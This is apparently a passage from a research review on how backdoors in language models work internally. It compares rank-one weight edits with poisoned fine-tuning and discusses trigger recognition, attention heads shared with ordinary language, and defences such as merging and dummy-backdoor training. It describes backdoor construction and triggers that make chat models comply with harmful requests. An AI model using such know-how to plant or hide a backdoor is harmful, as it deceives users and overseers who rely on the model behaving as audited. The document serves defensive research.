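Lethe averages along an arc instead of a straight line, but the two are nearly the same for models that are close together. Merging therefore multiplies the backdoor's weight change by $1-t$, whether that change is a rank-one edit in one matrix or a small shift in every weight. Clean training also pushes the model towards the correct answer.

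For an edit, the merged matrix adds only $1-t$ times the intended signal when the trigger appears. This loss can stop the behaviour altogether, as happened with many prompts when Grimes and colleagues lengthened the stored key. A fine-tuned backdoor may depend on changes in several layers, and weakening each of them could reduce its signal even more. Lethe therefore exploits the fact that both kinds of backdoor are departures from a clean model that the defender still has. We can't tell from its success which attention heads or MLP layers the backdoors use.

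More targeted interventions could reveal more about mechanism, but researchers have tested most of them on only one kind of backdoor. They have tried the shared mask on edits, and the backdoor vector and the projection of the trigger's token on fine-tuned backdoors. BEEAR comes closer to a common test, because it is based on the assumption that a trigger shifts the model's internal vectors in a fairly uniform way. It lowered the ASR of every backdoor in the table, though by very different amounts. This is weak evidence that similar internal shifts can produce both kinds of behaviour. But BEEAR searches for any shift that brings out the bad behaviour, without checking that the trigger causes the same shift, and then retrains the model. It could therefore work on two backdoors that reach similar internal states through quite different mechanisms.

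## Which parts are built and which are reused

A backdoor has to detect the trigger, link it to a response and produce that response. Each step can reuse something the model already does or depend on something new. In an edited backdoor, it is fairly easy to tell which steps are new because the edit leaves nearly all the weights unchanged. Finding this out for a trained backdoor takes experiments, and the most detailed ones so far study triggers that change the language a model writes in.

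### What an edit adds

Meng and colleagues compute an edit's key by running the unedited model, so the activations that identify the trigger exist before the edit. If the edit changes only one matrix, the original and edited models compute the same activations for a given prompt until they reach that matrix.

The update has an input direction, $C^{-1}k_*$, which measures how well the current key matches the trigger's, and an output direction, which adds the signal. It makes more sense to treat the input direction as part of the link than as a new trigger detector, because it only takes a weighted sum of existing activations. Those activations already distinguished "tq" from other words, and the edit makes one layer respond to the difference. The input direction could still count as a new detector, since the original model presumably didn't compute that particular score.

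The later layers then produce the response with their original weights, because the editor chose $v_*$ so that they would. These layers may still behave unusually. For example, their attention heads may attend too much to the edited position, as Wang and colleagues measured for edited facts.

### Why training need not take the same route

Knowledge editing therefore shows that one new association can be enough for a working backdoor. The clearest examples are the single rank-one edits of Grimes and colleagues, because *BadEdit* stores many keys and changes three matrices.

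A small change to the original model's weights can produce the required behaviour, but fine-tuning won't necessarily arrive at that change. The training objective depends only on the model's answers, so a solution with a new trigger detector and a new path to the output can score as well as one that adds a single link. Gradient descent also changes every trainable matrix at once, wherever a change lowers the loss.

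When Lamparth and Reuel froze the MLP layers of their toy model during poisoned training, the model still learned a backdoor with its other weights, although the effect was 60% smaller and training took 50% longer. *Behemoth* (2026) found that editing and fine-tuning worked best in different layers for facts in synthetic data. Activation patching on the attention layers singled out the first layer, where ROME edits also worked best. Fine-tuning changed the facts equally well in the last layers and did less damage to the model's other answers there. These results don't show what each method builds, but they are a reason not to assume that fine-tuning changes the same parts of a model as an edit does.

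Writing weights directly doesn't have to rely on reuse either. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Microsoft researchers reported in November 2026 that they had built a backdoor from nearly unused neurons. In theory, direct construction can also produce backdoors that training can't. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that someone who sets the weights of certain simple networks can hide a backdoor from every efficient audit. For poisoned fine-tuning, Khilar cites Kaneko's opposing argument that training has to learn the trigger detector from examples, so it can't produce a detector that is too hard to learn.

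### How trained models recognise a trigger

Some trained models do develop new structure for recognising the trigger. In Lamparth and Reuel's backdoored toy model, the trigger word formed a separate cluster in the residual stream, and this cluster was absent from the model without the backdoor. The comparison with a clean model makes this better evidence than a probe that finds the trigger but is tested only on a backdoored model.

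The traces that Khilar found in early weights also suggest that fine-tuning builds new parts. Khilar also trained the models on decoys, which share some of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers, so the traces aren't just a response to any unusual opening. But the backdoor survived when Khilar reset those weights, so fine-tuning had apparently built a response to the trigger that the backdoor didn't need.

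*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* offers the best evidence that trigger recognition can be entirely reused. A fixed vector was added to every prompt, and such a vector can't detect the trigger. The unchanged model must therefore have made the behavior depend on the trigger, probably by attending to the trigger when it was present.

To test this, the researchers looked at queries, the vectors a position uses to select what to attend to. The backdoor stopped working when they copied the last token's queries from the original model into the altered one in every layer. They call this evidence preliminary. It is also another existence proof, because they trained the vector directly. They found that LoRA adapters for several other tasks mostly add a single direction, but they left the backdoor adapter out of that comparison.

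A trigger made of several words probably requires the model to build more. The French trigger in the Gaperon models consists of three Latin words, split into nine tokens. Kulumba and colleagues found that it worked 98.9% of the time in the planted order, about 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and 69.8% of the time in reverse order. When they shuffled the tokens across word boundaries, the models favoured French on only 12% of prompts.

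Their explanation is that attention heads first assemble each word from its tokens, then add the words together in a way that depends little on their order. Models must assemble words from tokens in all text, so the assembly step may well be reused. Treating these three words together as a signal to write French is presumably new, since ordinary text wouldn't train a model to do this.

### Attention heads shared with ordinary language

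Lasnier and colleagues asked whether the French and German triggers in the three Gaperon models (1, 8 and 24 billion parameters) work through the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. To find the trigger heads, they gave each model English passages followed by a fake Latin trigger. They then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation.

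They searched for the language heads without using triggers. They again started from English passages, but replaced each head's output with its average output on passages in the target language. They then compared the ten highest-scoring heads from the two searches.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets as the number of shared members divided by the number of members in either set. For two sets of ten heads, $A$ and $B$, that share $X$ heads, it is

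$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{X}{20 - X}.$$

The index is 0 if the sets share nothing and 1 if they are identical. Lasnier and colleagues found values from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning that three to six of the ten heads were the same. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the searches found five heads in common for French and six for German. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

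In each model, the most strongly shared head also produced similar outputs after a trigger and in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The similarity was closer to zero between different languages. The models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so these heads aren't a by-product of the planted triggers.

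Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components rather than form new circuits. Their results are stronger evidence that components are shared than that no new circuits form. Four to seven of the top ten trigger heads were not among the top ten language heads. Some of these may be new, while others may have narrowly missed the cut-off. The index doesn't account for how much each head matters, and the comparison leaves out MLP layers.

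Random sets of heads are also a weak baseline, because both searches favour heads that make a French token more probable. A head that helps to write French will therefore tend to appear in both, whatever made the model switch to French. The overlap is evidence about how the model carries out the response, but it is little evidence about how the model recognises the trigger or links it to French.

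The overlap shows that the triggers and the language functions share heads, but not that the triggers took over "existing" heads, because the models learned both during pre-training. With a fine-tuned backdoor, the model has its ordinary language ability before it learns the trigger.

Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German continuations than removing random heads did, both after the trigger and after German text. For French, removing the shared heads had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models other ways to produce it. That is plausible, but it means that the French trigger can work without the shared heads in the larger models. The measure could also hide an effect, because it covers the whole continuation, and after a few French words the model can predict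 more French without the trigger.

### A separate path through the middle layers

Kulumba and colleagues argue that the trigger's signal takes a separate path before it reaches the shared components that produce the output. In the 8-billion-parameter model, their probes correctly classified ordinary French in every layer. They classified triggered text as English in layers 17 to 26, even though the switch to French still depended on the trigger's signal in those layers.

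The probes may have been right, though. Apart from the Latin words, the triggered text is English, and the model may represent the language it has read separately from the language it is about to write. A better comparison is an English request for a translation into French, which also requires French output after English text. If the trigger used the same path as such a request, there would be little evidence that the backdoor relies on anything new.

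*LLM Forensics* makes this comparison with sparse autoencoders. In layer 15 of the same model, individual features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly from translation requests and ordinary text. Removing selected features from the residual stream cut the rate of switching to French from 82% to 3%, and to German from 92% to 0%. The backdoor's signal in the middle of the network therefore seems at least partly separate from the signal for ordinary translation.

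After the last layer, however, the top French features mostly promoted common French words and were also active on much text without the trigger. Removing them didn't stop the switch. By that point, the signal had apparently become ordinary French output.

Autoencoders trained on text without triggers give further evidence of a separate path, because their features could change the output language but didn't preserve the trigger's signal. In layer 15, some of these features made the model continue clean English prompts in French 91% of the time and in German 93% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the triggers switched the language only 16% of the time for French and 0% for German.

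These results fit a backdoor that builds its own signal and then passes it to existing language machinery. They don't prove it, because autoencoders often reconstruct rare content badly whether or not it belongs to a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* also didn't use fake Latin triggers as a control, so some of the features might respond to any similar Latin phrase. The paper found features shared between the French and German triggers in the 8-billion-parameter model but none in the 1-billion-parameter model. Without that control, the shared features may be a general trigger detector or may just respond to grand-sounding Latin.

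The shared heads and the separate path are compatible if they are at different depths. The three most clearly shared French heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probes miss the signal. But by Kulumba and colleagues' measure, attention in layer 17 and the last MLP together account for about 84% of the effect, which leaves little for everything else. The two groups used different baselines and measured the switch differently, so it isn't clear how much the late heads contribute. Kulumba and colleagues also say that the last MLP processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, but they measured its contribution only on triggered and scrambled prompts.

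### Different triggers with the same response

The Gaperon backdoors come from pre-training. For backdoors learned by fine-tuning, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared pairs of triggers that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. Some triggers were words or strings, while others were writing styles or sentence structures. For each trigger $t$ and layer $l$, the researchers averaged the change it caused at the last token over 50 prompts:

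$$\text{TAC}_l(t) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_x \big(h_l(x \text{ with } t) - h_l(x)\big).$$

In the early layers, the similarity between these shifts depended on the kinds of trigger. From the middle layers onward, the shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, and mostly 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds. This pattern suggests that the model recognizes different kinds of trigger separately, then uses a shared mechanism to produce the backdoor behavior.

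If the two backdoors in a pair share an execution path, they aren't necessarily reusing one the original model had. Both were trained into the same model, so training could have built the path they share. Iwahana and colleagues point out that some of the similarity may also come from similar responses, since the model is about to comply in both cases. It would help to know whether the shifts resemble the difference in the original model between requests it answers and requests it refuses.

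Their defence uses the same idea. They train a backdoor with a known trigger into the suspect model and then train it out, which also greatly reduces the ASR of the unknown backdoor. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, but the second step trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which could weaken any backdoor of this type. The backdoor vector of Yu and colleagues is also inconclusive evidence of reuse, because they added it only to models that already had the backdoor. The evidence that execution is reused would be much stronger if the vector also worked in the original model.

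### No direct comparison yet

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have installed the same trigger and behaviour in the same model by both knowledge editing and poisoned fine-tuning, then run the same causal analysis on both. Cao and colleagues applied the same measurements to edits and fine-tuning, but they studied facts, which have no separate trigger to recognise.

The closest study of backdoors is *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, but it compares direct weight edits with poisoned fine-tuning only by the models' behaviour and the number of weights changed. Wang and colleagues looked inside two other edits. The record of one includes a proposed path that depends on the trigger's position, and the weight changes in the other were concentrated in the last attention module. They caution that neither observation establishes a causal mechanism. In their main comparison, edits by the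 two language models that wrote these edits also failed to install a working backdoor, with attack success rates of 0.9% and 3.5%.

A researcher could directly test which parts are built and which are reused by running the backdoored model up to some layer and the original model from there on. An edited backdoor would still work if the swap came at any layer above the edit, because the later weights are identical in both models. If a fine-tuned backdoor failed with the swap at the same layer, training must have changed something above that layer that the response needs. Khilar's resets are a limited version of this test. They showed that no single group of four late layers had to change, but the backdoor may still have needed changes somewhere in the late layers.
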